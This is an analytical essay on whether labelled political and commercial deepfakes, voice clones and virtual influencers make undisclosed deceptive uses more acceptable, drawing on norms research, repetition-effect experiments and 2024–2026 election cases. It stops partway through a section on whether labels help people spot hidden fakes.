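# Do Disclosed Uses of Deceptive AI Make Its Misuse More Acceptable?

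## What the question means and how it could be answered

Generative AI systems can now produce speech, pictures and video of people that many viewers and listeners take for genuine recordings. Political parties, advertisers, charities and public bodies use these systems to imitate real people or present invented ones, and they often disclose it. Swindlers and anonymous propagandists use the same systems without disclosing it. Some critics hold that the disclosed uses make the undisclosed ones easier to excuse and, in time, more common. Others think disclosure has the opposite effect or makes little difference. The answer matters to legislators and platforms, and also to AI developers, because their usage policies (the published rules on what customers may do with a model) must either allow or forbid a campaign to make a labelled imitation of its opponent.

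### Capability and use

A deceptive capability is an AI system's ability to produce a voice, face, video or persona that people take for a real person or event. A system has this capability regardless of how people use it. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) discusses both a Florida museum that greets visitors with a talking Salvador Dalí and a 2022 video in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. These are very different uses of much the same capability.

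Three products of this capability come up often. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or sound that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A virtual influencer is an invented character with social media accounts that promotes products or causes. None of these definitions includes an intent to deceive, but much of the literature adds one. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed publications and found a stated or implied definition in 659 of them. Deceptive uses featured in 94.7 percent of those and non-deceptive uses in 16.7 percent, with some papers covering both. A language model did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate, but the imbalance is far too large to be explained by sorting errors. The association with deception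 goes back to the word's origin in November 2017, when a Reddit user posted face-swapped sexual videos of people who had not consented.

If a deepfake is deceptive by definition, a disclosed deepfake is nearly a contradiction, and nobody can ask whether disclosed deepfakes make undisclosed ones more acceptable. Liu and his co-authors therefore treat intent separately from technique. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) does the same, sorting fakes by medium, intent and how they were generated.

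### Who knows, and who agreed

Two questions do most of the work in sorting uses. Does the maker tell the audience that the content is AI-made? If so, it is a disclosed use, and the notice that does the telling, on the content or beside it, is a label. American election law calls it a disclaimer. More than thirty US states had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, and according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, a disclaimer requirement is the most common kind. The other question is whether the person imitated agreed. The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations:

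- Audience told, person agreed: an actor licenses her likeness to a company that sells scripted AI presenters, and the customer puts a notice on the screen.
- Audience told, person did not agree: Britain's Channel 4 broadcast a deepfake Queen's Christmas message in 2020, making the technique plain but, as *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) points out, without her agreement.
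- Audience not told, person agreed: Indian candidates commissioned versions of their own speeches dubbed into other languages, which Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, call "auth fakes".
- Audience not told, person did not agree: voters in New Hampshire got a call in January 2024 in what seemed to be Joe Biden's voice, a case that *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes.

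Consent is hard to use as a test when the person depicted is invented or dead, since neither can agree or refuse. Public figures are also a hard case, because few people think a satirist needs the president's permission. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), which reviews eleven cases under a framework from the non-profit Partnership on AI, advises creators to seek consent whenever they use a real person's likeness, but also to consider power dynamics when the content is satire.

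How clearly viewers are told that footage is faked is a matter of degree. In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Tobias Flattery argues that a line in the closing credits hardly counts as telling them, because the maker can foresee that many will miss it. He thinks a prominent notice during the faked passage would be enough, but that almost nobody would use one because it spoils the viewing. The subject's consent doesn't tell the audience that the footage is faked either. For example, the charity Malaria No More UK released a video in which David Beckham seems to speak nine languages, without disclosing that he spoke only English. On Flattery's account, the charity probably fell short of honesty even though its cause was good.

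Disclosure is the main variable to study in testing whether open use spreads hidden use. Studies also need to account for consent, mainly because it can confound the results. Someone who objects to the fake Queen may object to the discourtesy of imitating her without her consent, not to the technology, and a survey with only the question "Is this acceptable?" would not distinguish between the two objections.

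### Fakes that fool nobody

Many political deepfakes could not deceive anyone and are not meant to. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race and found that 78.3 percent were unrealistic, such as those showing candidates as superheroes or opponents as film villains. Only 11.6 percent were both realistic and hostile, the kind most people picture when they hear "deepfake". The sample comes from a database of incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss a forgery good enough to pass as real. Even so, about fifteen realistic deepfakes is not many for a presidential election.

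These fakes can still persuade people. Daepp and her co-authors interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. One Indian consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team deliberately made a picture of a candidate cartoonish so viewers would know it was made with AI. He said people who follow the message "do not care whether the image is real".

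An obvious fake is not necessarily a disclosed one. Daepp and colleagues count a fake as "obvious" if it either carries a watermark or simply looks like a cartoon. That definition helps them isolate the dangerous cases, but it suits this question less well, because the question is about the effect of telling the audience, which supposedly either protects the rule against deception or gives cover to those who break it. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a parody of Donald Trump as a baby that carried YouTube's notice for altered or synthetic content, and a video from Senator John Cornyn that showed a rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" and had no disclosure. Neither would fool many people, but only the first told the audience that it was altered or synthetic.

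A deepfake can be well rendered and still be obviously fake. Flattery and Miller use the term "overt deepfake" for one that most reasonable viewers would see is neither real nor meant to seem real. Their example is a technically convincing video that puts Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, where the mismatch shows that it is fake. A campaign might become comfortable with overt deepfakes and still consider a forged confession unacceptable, so a rise in overt deepfakes is weak evidence that anyone has become more tolerant of deceptive ones.

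### Two kinds of norm

"Acceptable" can refer to what most people do or to what most people approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls the first kind of norm descriptive and the second injunctive. Both influence behaviour through a person's beliefs about others, which may be wrong. People use descriptive norms as a shortcut, assuming that what everyone does is probably sensible. Injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of praise or blame.

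Normalization is a fall in disapproval of a practice because the practice has become familiar, common or respectable. It can act on either norm. A consultant who sees labelled deepfakes from every campaign may conclude that the whole trade uses them, while still thinking the public dislikes them. If a well-regarded charity makes one and nobody complains, he may conclude that the public no longer minds. Familiarity alone might also be enough to reduce disapproval. In the moral repetition effect, a wrong seems less wrong to people who have encountered the same description of it before, and this may extend to fakes.

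Cialdini and his co-authors also showed how to test whether a norm changes conduct. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital garage, with no bin nearby, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. When the garage was clean, 11 percent littered, compared with 41 percent when it was strewn with rubbish. An accomplice dropped a handbill in front of half the drivers to draw their attention to the floor, and among them the gap widened to 6 percent against 54 percent. All the drivers had the same handbill and the same easy opportunity to drop it, so neither can explain the difference.

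In the clean garage, 6 percent of drivers who saw someone litter went on to litter themselves, compared with 14 percent of those who saw nobody do it. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, and neither was a similar one in the follow-up at an amusement park. If the effect is real, a conspicuous breach can remind people of a rule that everyone else is following. The first labelled deepfake from a major party might then have a quite different effect from the hundredth. A stranger decides to litter in a split second, whereas a political ad passes through consultants and lawyers, so the garage study is a better guide to method than to the size of any effect.

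### The claim as a chain

The claim that open use makes misuse more acceptable and more common has three links, and it needs all of them.

1. A respected actor, such as a national party or a well-known charity, makes a disclosed use.
2. People who learn of it disapprove less of the technique, or come to believe that everyone uses it.
3. Others then make more hidden or harmful uses than they would have made otherwise.

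Disclosed use could also do harm without changing norms. Through implied authenticity, people may infer that unlabeled content is real because other content carries a label. Through the liar's dividend, someone can dismiss true evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' worry that voters will start doubting what is real as AI campaign ads spread. Both effects could grow even if people disapproved of deception as much as before, so they count against disclosed use but are not evidence that it makes misuse more acceptable.

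A version of the chain already circulates in the press. In June 2026 the fact-checking site PolitiFact wrote that campaigns had avoided generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public, but that there were signs of this changing. It pointed to the Trump administration's own use of AI imagery. The order of events seems to fit. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 AI political ads, 48 percent of them with a disclaimer. By October, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had none, in a cycle where spending had risen from almost nothing.

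Cheaper tools would produce the same sequence even if norms played no part. *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) described a fall in the cost of large-scale disinformation, and in May 2026 The Express Tribune cited strategists who praised AI video for saving time and money. When a technique gets cheaper, honest and dishonest users both take it up. The honest uses are likely to be recorded first, because a labelled fake can be counted on the day of release, while a hidden one is counted only when somebody catches it. Michael Franz, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, said that its figures understate spending because the federal government and many states do not require labels. Better detection of unlabelled ads would therefore lower the labelled share even if no campaign changed its behaviour.

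Evidence of the respected actor's use is the easy part to gather. This requires a dated record of who made what and how clearly they labelled it, and some reason to think that the people it supposedly influenced knew about it and respected its maker.

Researchers would need experiments to test the shift in attitudes. They would show some people a disclosed use by a respected actor and others nothing or an ordinary ad, then ask everyone how wrong the technique is and how common they think it is. They would need to ask about hidden uses separately. If people soften towards labelled fakes but stay just as hostile to unlabelled ones, disclosed use has not made hidden use more acceptable to them. Much of the work on this link is still theoretical. *AI, Deepfakes, and the Normalization of Digital Harm*, a conference paper, proposes that repeated exposure to deepfakes desensitizes young adults and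 so normalizes the content, but it leaves the empirical tests to future work.

The effect on misuse is the hardest to establish, because questionnaires measure attitudes rather than conduct. The ideal comparison, as in the parking garage, would be between people who have the same tools at the same price and differ only in what they have seen others do. Outside a laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be countries or industries that got the same software at the same time, where a leading party or brand was the first to use it openly in some but held back in others. Hidden use should climb about equally in both groups if price drives it, but faster where someone respectable went first if open use encourages it. In that second case, the hidden use would probably also take the same form as the open use, so that open use of voice clones would lead to hidden use of voice clones.

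### Three views

One view is that using deceptive AI openly makes its misuse more acceptable. Pawelec and Łabuz, writing in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture, and Society*, worry that even the friendly word "softfake", for AI content that flatters a candidate, could lead to public and political indifference to digital manipulation.

The opposite view is that disclosed use protects the rule against deception, because people learn from the labels what AI can do and come to see a missing or removed label as evidence of bad intent.

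The remaining view is that misuse depends less on norms than on what the software can do, what it costs, who profits and who risks getting caught.

Norms and incentives are harder to separate than that contrast suggests. One of the Indian creators Daepp and colleagues interviewed, who founded a marketing firm, said he avoids shady work because clients would stop hiring him if they found out. His incentive comes from other people's disapproval, so if open use reduced that disapproval, it would weaken the incentive too.

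## The view that respectable use lowers the bar for everyone

People who hold this view think that most campaigns and companies avoid making fakes of real people because they fear public disgust, and that this disgust weakens when respectable organisations openly publish such fakes.

The targets of AI ads tend to warn that the ads will lead to something worse. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) quotes two of them. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said that deepfake ads of him getting beauty treatments were a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate". Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky, called fake or misleading AI images "the beginning of a very dangerous path for our democracy". These remarks are weak as arguments because both men were complaining about ads against themselves in the middle of a campaign.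 The ads that upset Ossoff also did not disclose the use of AI, so his complaint isn't really about disclosed use.

In a better version of the argument, people start out objecting to any realistic fake of a politician, labelled or not, because they dislike seeing words put in someone's mouth. Then a national party makes one, labels it, and answers its critics by pointing to the label. If the public accepts that answer, it has given up its objection to the faking, and only the label still separates a legitimate ad from a dishonest one. Labels are easy to shrink or leave out, and a consultant who would never have forged an opponent's voice from scratch may not feel he is doing anything very wrong when he drops a line of small print.

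Ads with and without the notice ran in the 2026 midterms. In Michigan, the political group Front Line Action ran an ad that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America", and it disclosed the use of AI in writing and aloud. The Ossoff ads had no notice, and Georgia law doesn't require one. The ads are otherwise much alike, since each shows an opponent in a scene that never happened.

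That doesn't show that one sort of ad led to the other. For the view to be right, acceptance must somehow spread from disclosed uses to hidden ones. The five main ways it could spread are familiarity, small steps, a feeling that disclosure gives permission, pressure to match a rival, and the example of a respected person or organization.

### The argument over "softfakes"

Pawelec and Łabuz give the most developed academic version of this worry in their objection to the word "softfake". The word describes content that campaigns use to address voters in other languages, produce endorsements (some from dead people), make politicians look likeable or flawless, hold two-way conversations with voters, tailor ads to individuals, and keep campaigning under real or alleged repression. Pawelec and Łabuz think none of this content should be called soft, because it has great potential to manipulate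 and deceive. They add that it fragments political debate and raises questions of human dignity. They also argue that if the word makes people indifferent, it could obstruct regulation.

Voters can learn from a label that the dead leader never recorded the endorsement, for example, but not whether he would have supported the candidate. The message is meant to make them believe that he would have.

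In practice, the word "softfake" also covers material that is hard to call friendly. *Fact check* (2024), from the German public broadcaster DW, illustrates "so-called softfakes" with a video from the Brandenburg branch of the far-right AfD. One scene shows a blond, blue-eyed man checking his ballot paper, and another shows a group of veiled women walking down a street.

Pawelec (2022) set out the democratic theory behind the objection. She argued that deepfakes lower the quality of public deliberation and erode citizens' empathy and respect for one another, which makes collective decisions less legitimate. She considered fears of deepfakes manipulating elections mostly speculative, but thought the fears themselves did further damage. In *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, Łabuz and Strnad (2025) describe politicians in South Korea and elsewhere who use deepfakes to change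 how they come across or to hide weaknesses in their performance. They concede that this might sometimes raise participation, but still regard it as manipulation.

Wack and colleagues take the opposite approach to the same material. Most of the deepfakes they studied were not meant to mislead, and many were made to improve a candidate's reputation. They warn that overlooking this variety may lead to misguided policies.

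Both descriptions can be right. A campaign may not want to mislead anyone about how it made a video, yet still hope the video gives voters a warmer impression of the candidate than he would himself. Whether the word "softfake" makes people indifferent is a separate, factual question that would be easy to test. Researchers could show two groups the same labelled video, calling it a softfake to one group and a deepfake to the other, and ask both whether the law should restrict it. Without such a test, Pawelec and Łabuz's claim about the word is only a plausible prediction.

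### Familiarity

The evidence is strongest for familiarity, although it comes from studies of fake news and other wrongs, not deepfakes. *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2020) reports four experiments and a pilot with a total of 2,587 people. In Experiment 1, 138 Americans saw six false political headlines four times each and rated them for qualities such as how funny or well written they were. After some filler questions, they judged those six headlines and six new ones. The researchers told them beforehand that all the headlines were fake and that fact-checkers had confirmed the events did not happen. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' condemnation of publishing the headlines averaged 66.4 for the familiar ones and 70.4 for the new ones. Participants were also slightly more willing to "like" or share the familiar headlines, and slightly less willing to block an acquaintance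 who posted them.

Participants minded the familiar headlines less than the new ones, even though they knew the headlines were false. They rated the familiar headlines as no more accurate, and they mistook a fake headline for a true one less than 6 percent of the time. The difference remained when the researchers excluded those mistakes, so it can't be explained by the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable. This is a reason to doubt that a label is enough to keep people disapproving.

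Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 796 people but, like the pilot, showed them the familiar headlines only once beforehand. A smaller gap remained, with familiar headlines scoring 75.7 and new ones 77.1. In Experiment 4, Effron and Raj left out the warning and asked 296 people how unethical it would be to share each headline. The familiar ones scored 52.8 and the new ones 57.4. Without a warning, the familiar headlines also seemed more accurate, likeable and popular, and adjusting for those differences reduced the gap from 4.6 points to 2.0. Each participant then had to choose four of the twelve headlines to pass on to people in a later study. They chose an average of 2.25 familiar ones, compared with the 2 expected by chance. This was the paper's only measure of actual conduct, and participants did not have the option of sharing nothing.

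Effron and Raj suspected that familiar claims feel true, even to people who reject them, because they are easier to process, but they did not test the idea directly. Effron's follow-up, *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022), pointed to reduced anger instead. According to Pillai, Fazio and Effron's summary in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, people feel less angry when they read about a wrong again, and the less angry they feel, the less unethical they think it is. In two of the 2022 experiments, which used headlines about corporate misconduct, repetition lowered ratings of how unethical the conduct was by about 3 points. In another, judgements softened between the first and second reading but not detectably between the second and the sixth.

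Laboratory participants read everything in one sitting, so Pillai and colleagues moved the experiment to people's phones. For 15 days in 2021, they texted 607 Americans five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The headlines included eight false ones that each person saw two to sixteen times, counting the final survey. On the sixteenth day, participants rated those eight alongside eight new ones. The repeated wrongdoing scored 79.40 and the new wrongdoing 80.85.

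That gap is about half the size of the one in Effron's laboratory. It grew more and more slowly as viewings increased, with each doubling lowering the rating by roughly another half a point. At that rate, a ten-point drop would take more than a quarter of a million viewings. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it gives some idea of how little repetition alone is likely to weaken a strong moral objection. Pillai and colleagues argue that small shifts could still matter across millions of social media users. They could if many of those users were already close to tolerating the thing in question, but an average of 79 out of 100 suggests that most were not.

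The researchers also asked how angry each item made people and how unusual it seemed. Anger accounted for the larger part of the effect. The sense that the wrong was common accounted for about a quarter as much, and it is the closest parallel here to a consultant concluding that the whole trade uses deepfakes. This sort of analysis can't establish causes, and Effron's earlier experiments had found only inconsistent support for the role of perceived commonness.

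If the effect depends mostly on anger, it may not apply to a charming AI avatar, which makes few people angry to begin with. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied flattering stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented". They explained to 90 Americans why judging people by stereotypes does harm, then asked how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the group. Stereotypes that participants had seen shortly before scored 42.1, and the others 44.2. The statistical support is fairly weak, but the result suggests that repetition can soften judgements of pleasant-sounding wrongs too.

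### From one headline to a whole technique

The argument that a party's labelled deepfake makes people more tolerant of somebody else's unlabelled one goes much further than these studies, which each repeated the same item, such as a headline, a corporate misdeed or a stereotype. Pillai and colleagues expect varied descriptions of one wrong to have a similar effect, but they note that this still needs testing. Even that effect would be limited to one wrong and wouldn't cover a whole category of them.

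The experiments couldn't have detected a general softening toward fake news. Effron and Raj compared each person's ratings of fake headlines they had already seen with their ratings of fake headlines that were new to them. If 24 viewings of fake headlines had made everyone more relaxed about fake news in general, ratings of the new headlines would have fallen too, and the comparison would have missed the change. It could detect only softening specific to the headlines a person had already seen. The results are therefore not evidence for or against a broader effect. To find one, researchers would need a second group that had seen no fake headlines beforehand.

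The warning also came later than the label on a disclosed deepfake does. Effron and Raj gave it after the repeated viewings, just before people made their judgments, whereas a label on a political ad is there the first time anyone watches. The label may lead viewers to treat the ad as a performance from the start. They might then feel little anger for repetition to reduce, or they might get used to the technique faster because it never bothered them.

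No known experiment has shown people labelled deepfakes and then measured their approval of undisclosed ones. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) came close to this design. The researchers showed 20 face images to a randomly chosen group of participants and told them that all 20 were deepfakes. They then tested how well people could spot other deepfakes, but did not measure what anyone thought of making them. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), people watched labelled deepfakes of Joe Biden, and the researchers found no change in attitudes towards him. That finding concerns people's opinions of Biden, not their opinions of making deepfakes of him.

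### Time to think

Even the softening of judgements about single headlines may depend on how quickly people judge. In Experiment 3, Effron and Raj told some of their 761 participants to go with their first instinct and told the others to think hard and type two reasons before each rating. Familiarity lowered the quick ratings by 2.8 points (65.4 against 68.2) and the slow ones by 1.4 (70.1 against 71.6). The difference between these effects fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis, but was significant when the researchers left out headlines that participants had mistaken for true ones. Effron and Raj sensibly did not conclude that deliberation weakens the effect. Thinking hard more clearly raised condemnation of all the headlines, by about 4 points, nearly twice the average reduction from familiarity.

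In *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026) report five experiments with 2,509 American and British social media users. Participants who listed reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical became less willing to share fake news, even when it was flagged as false. The reduction was larger for fake news that suited their own politics, which is encouraging because one would expect people to be most forgiving of it.

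Campaigns probably don't get the benefit of deliberation automatically, even though many people work on an ad before it is broadcast. In the 2026 experiments, moral deliberation reduced sharing even relative to a comparison group that deliberated about something other than morality. A campaign team can spend two days discussing an ad's legal risk and its effect on swing voters without asking whether the ad is morally right.

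Accuracy prompts may also have less effect when the fake is harmless. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, ran a survey experiment with 525 Colombians, some of whom first judged the accuracy of a headline. Judging the headline lowered their intention to share fake news, but had no statistically significant effect on their intention to share a harmless AI-generated video. Perhaps people don't think a harmless deepfake breaks the rule against falsehood, as critics of the word "softfake" would fear. Or perhaps they rightly saw no reason to hold back a harmless video.

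### Small steps

On this view, familiarity makes audiences more accepting of fakes, and gradual change does the same to the people who make them. A campaign might begin with a labelled cartoon, move on to a labelled realistic scene, and then make the label too small to read, without any single change seeming large enough to refuse.

Experiments on lying for money give this view some support, but the result depends on how people are paid. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 76 students rolled a computerised die in each of 20 rounds and wrote down the first throw by hand. Higher numbers earned more, and a cover story about a software fault led the students to think nobody could check their reports, though the computer kept a record. Lying rose steadily over the 20 rounds when pay depended on one round chosen at random, but rose and then fell when students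 were paid for every round. In two further experiments that also paid for every round, lying kept rising among students who were dissatisfied with their pay.

Wu and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies had disagreed. Garrett and colleagues, who paid participants for one random round, had found that lies escalated. Effron and colleagues, who paid participants the running total, had found that people held back until the end and then took a last opportunity to cheat. An election is decided once, which is more like the random round than the running total, but the analogy is very loose.

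The bigger problem is that the students started with a small lie, whereas a campaign that starts with a clearly labelled deepfake needn't have deceived anybody. The students also became more dishonest on their own, without following anyone else's example. Their behaviour makes it slightly more believable that a campaign could move from labelled to unlabelled fakes, but it is almost no evidence about whether one campaign's labelled ad leads a different campaign to leave its own unlabelled.

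### Disclosure felt as permission

Someone who discloses a fake may feel that he has done his duty and can now use it as he likes. Some ads from 2026 at least suggest that campaigns have become comfortable with disclosure, since they make it part of a joke at the opponent's expense. Solender describes one for Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, in which a fake Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, gives the disclosure in words the real Shapiro never said: "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." In New York, an ad for the Republican Bruce Blakeman said that his campaign had asked AI what a truthful ad from Governor Kathy Hochul would look like, then showed her in invented scenes.

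Saying that disclosure made these campaigns bolder would be a guess. In the defence of its El-Sayed ad that Solender quotes, Front Line Action relies on El-Sayed's own public statements and documented reporting, and doesn't mention the label.

The psychological theory of moral licensing would fit the guess. It holds that people who have just behaved well feel freer to behave badly, because the good deed protects their opinion of themselves. A consultant who had carefully labelled ten ads might excuse himself for leaving the eleventh unlabelled. The competing prediction is that he would label the eleventh as well, to stay consistent with his view of himself as an honest consultant.

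Bahník and Vranka (2022), in *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, tested these predictions against each other. Their 297 participants sorted 200 moving shapes by colour for small payments. Occasionally a shape came with a bribe for sorting it by the wrong rule, and each wrong sort took 200 points from a charity. One group was offered small bribes in the first half of the task and large ones in the second. People tend to turn down more of the small bribes, so the licensing theory predicts that this group would then be more willing to take large bribes than a control group offered bribes of all sizes throughout. The group was no more willing, and the difference, which was not significant, was in the direction that consistency predicts. In the control group, people who had taken one bribe were more likely to take the next.

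The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, but reviews of the licensing literature put the usual effect nearer 0.3, so it could have missed an ordinary licensing effect. Refusing a bribe is also a poor match for disclosing a fake, because the person who refuses gives up money, while a campaign that labels its ad still gets to run it. If disclosure does feel like permission, it may be because it requires so little sacrifice, and a bribery task can't test that.

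### Pressure to match a rival

A campaign can copy its rival's fakes without coming to think they are right. If the fakes seem to win votes, refusing to make any starts to look like choosing to lose on principle. The copying requires a change only in what campaigns think their opponents are doing, so telling consultants that the public hates deepfakes might not stop it.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. As voting began in 2024, hundreds of politicians were asking for the services of Divyendra Singh Jadoun, an Indian creator known for AI-made Bollywood sequences and television commercials. In a story the Sun Journal carried, he said more than half of them wanted "unethical" things. Some candidates asked for fake audio of competitors making gaffes, or for challengers' faces on pornographic images. Some campaigns wanted poor-quality fakes of their own candidate that they could release to cast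 doubt on any damaging real video. Jadoun said he turned down work meant to defame. He has a business to promote, though, and the requests could have come from candidates afraid of falling behind or from candidates who had simply discovered a cheap new service.

By 11 October 2026, most of the money spent on AI-generated ads in the US midterms had come from Republicans. Democrats had plenty of provocation to copy the tactic. Ossoff demanded that the ad against him come down, and James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas and a frequent target, said he had tried to ban such videos as a state legislator. Democrats may still take up the tactic in a later cycle, but nothing so far suggests that campaigns automatically copy a rival's fakes.

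*Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025) examines the related question of whether news of the other party's growing use of deepfakes polarizes partisans further. If it does, they might become more willing to forgive their own side for retaliating. That still wouldn't show whether campaigns actually retaliate.

### The example of a respected actor

The White House is the most prominent recent example. PolitiFact found that the White House's X account had made at least 14 posts involving AI since the start of Donald Trump's second term, not counting those on Trump's own account. Katherine Ognyanova, who studies communication at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact there was "no precedent for this regular dissemination of deepfakes from the Oval Office".

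In January 2026 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted a realistic altered version in which Levy Armstrong was crying. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, said officials who share AI-generated content invite ordinary people to do the same and give others in positions of power permission to share unlabelled synthetic content. This is very nearly the view discussed here, but he was responding to official AI content in general, much of which was never labelled.

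Undisclosed fakes on the same subject did spread at about that time. After a federal officer shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, AI-made videos circulated of women driving away from immigration officers and of people shouting at officers or throwing food at them. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, thought most came from accounts chasing clicks, and that some of the audience were opponents of the immigration agencies who watched them as a kind of fan fiction. Neither group seems likely to have needed the president's example to find such videos acceptable.

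An observation by David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, fits the theory better. The White House had already posted many cartoonish AI pictures that were unlikely to fool anyone. When critics attacked the Levy Armstrong picture, a White House official replied that the "memes will continue". Rand said that calling it a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke like the earlier cartoons, presumably to shield the administration from criticism. If he is right, the White House was using obvious fakes as cover for a deceptive one. But the same office made both, the earlier pictures could serve as cover because they looked like cartoons rather than because they carried a label, and the cover didn't prevent the criticism.

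The example's influence must also depend on who is watching. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, was troubled because he thinks people should be able to rely on what their government tells them. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who runs an influencer marketing firm, generally praised the White House's social media team and thought a fierce reaction was good because it helps a post go viral. Someone who shares Spikes's view is more likely to take the White House's example as a warning, while a consultant like Henry might well follow it.

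## The view that open use protects the rule against deception

Defenders of open use agree with its critics that public disapproval keeps most campaigns and companies from misusing deceptive AI. They expect labelled fakes to maintain that disapproval and direct it at people who hide that their content is fake.

A campaign that labels a fake concedes that viewers are entitled to know it is fake. If someone later catches the campaign leaving a label off, it can't easily claim that viewers didn't need one. Labelling also makes a breach easier to prove, because where makers usually label their fakes, a reporter can check for the label instead of having to argue about what the maker intended.

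Schwieter and Gandhi (2024), in *Vilify, Ridicule, Disinform*, describe a case consistent with this view. In 2023 Civic Platform, then the largest opposition party in Poland, ran an advert in which an AI imitation of the prime minister's voice read out leaked emails. The party disclosed its use of AI only after commentators criticised it for the advert. It apparently thought disclosure was at least part of what it owed them.

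Amnesty International's experience is mixed evidence for this view. In May 2023 it promoted a report on police brutality in Colombia with AI-generated pictures, including one of riot police dragging a woman away. It labelled them and explained that real photographs could have exposed protesters. Critics said the pictures damaged the credibility of Amnesty and the wider campaign against repression, and Amnesty took them down. The criticism suggests that a good reputation and a label aren't enough to make fake pictures acceptable. But an organisation that expects the same criticism whether or not it discloses has less reason to disclose.

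The argument also holds only if labelling is common. Most AI campaign videos in the 2026 American midterms had no disclaimer, so a voter who judged what was normal from them would have concluded that labels are optional.

### Uses worth keeping

Some disclosed uses are valuable in themselves. A candidate can address voters in a language she doesn't speak, and someone who can no longer speak can have a clone of his old voice read out his own words. Satirists have long invented lines for politicians. In Argentina's 2023 election, Sergio Massa's campaign gave supporters tools to make posters of him in the style of Soviet propaganda or an Indiana Jones film. Schwieter and Gandhi see this as a way for ordinary supporters to take part.

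The same campaign published, and later deleted, a video in which Massa's opponent Javier Milei seemed to explain how to set up a market in human organs. Massa distanced himself from the video when The New York Times asked about it. A rule that treated the posters and the video alike would be either too strict on the posters or too lax on the video.

Schwieter and Gandhi therefore urge policymakers to define fair uses of generative AI in campaigns. Their paper was a joint project of the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. They argue that a ban will become difficult or impossible as the technology becomes part of everyday communication. Instead, electoral law could require parties, politicians and campaign staff to label AI content and penalise those who don't.

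One of their own cases shows why a fair-use rule would have to require a label on the image itself. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, posted AI pictures of Donald Trump wrestling with police officers and made clear in the post that they were AI-generated. He put no notice on the pictures, so people who later saw them without his post had no warning.

Whether a use is fair also depends on more than disclosure. Norbert Kleinwächter, a politician from the far-right AfD, posted an unlabelled AI picture of angry migrants with a slogan against refugees, and said it needed no label because it was obviously an illustration. Schwieter and Gandhi think pictures like this may incite hatred even if the scene is fictitious, and a label would not have addressed that harm.

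A ban would also mostly restrict the people who comply with it. Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025), in *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*, point out that open-source models are widely available, so regulators can't rely on monitoring a few central distributors. Because content is cheap to produce, unofficial supporters can also spread misleading material without the party's involvement. They warn that blanket rules against deception could also block uses that help democracy.

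This is a good reason not to expect much from a ban, but a weaker reason to welcome open use. An anonymous forger won't stop just because a political party starts making labelled videos. Letting respectable users keep using the tools reduces deception only if their work makes the forger's job harder, most obviously by teaching the public what the tools can do.

### Can labelled fakes teach people to spot hidden ones?

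The early experiments were discouraging. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, participants judged about 60 percent of faces correctly. Those who had seen examples or received other help caught more fakes, and the more intensive the help, the more they caught. But they also mistook more real faces for fakes, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

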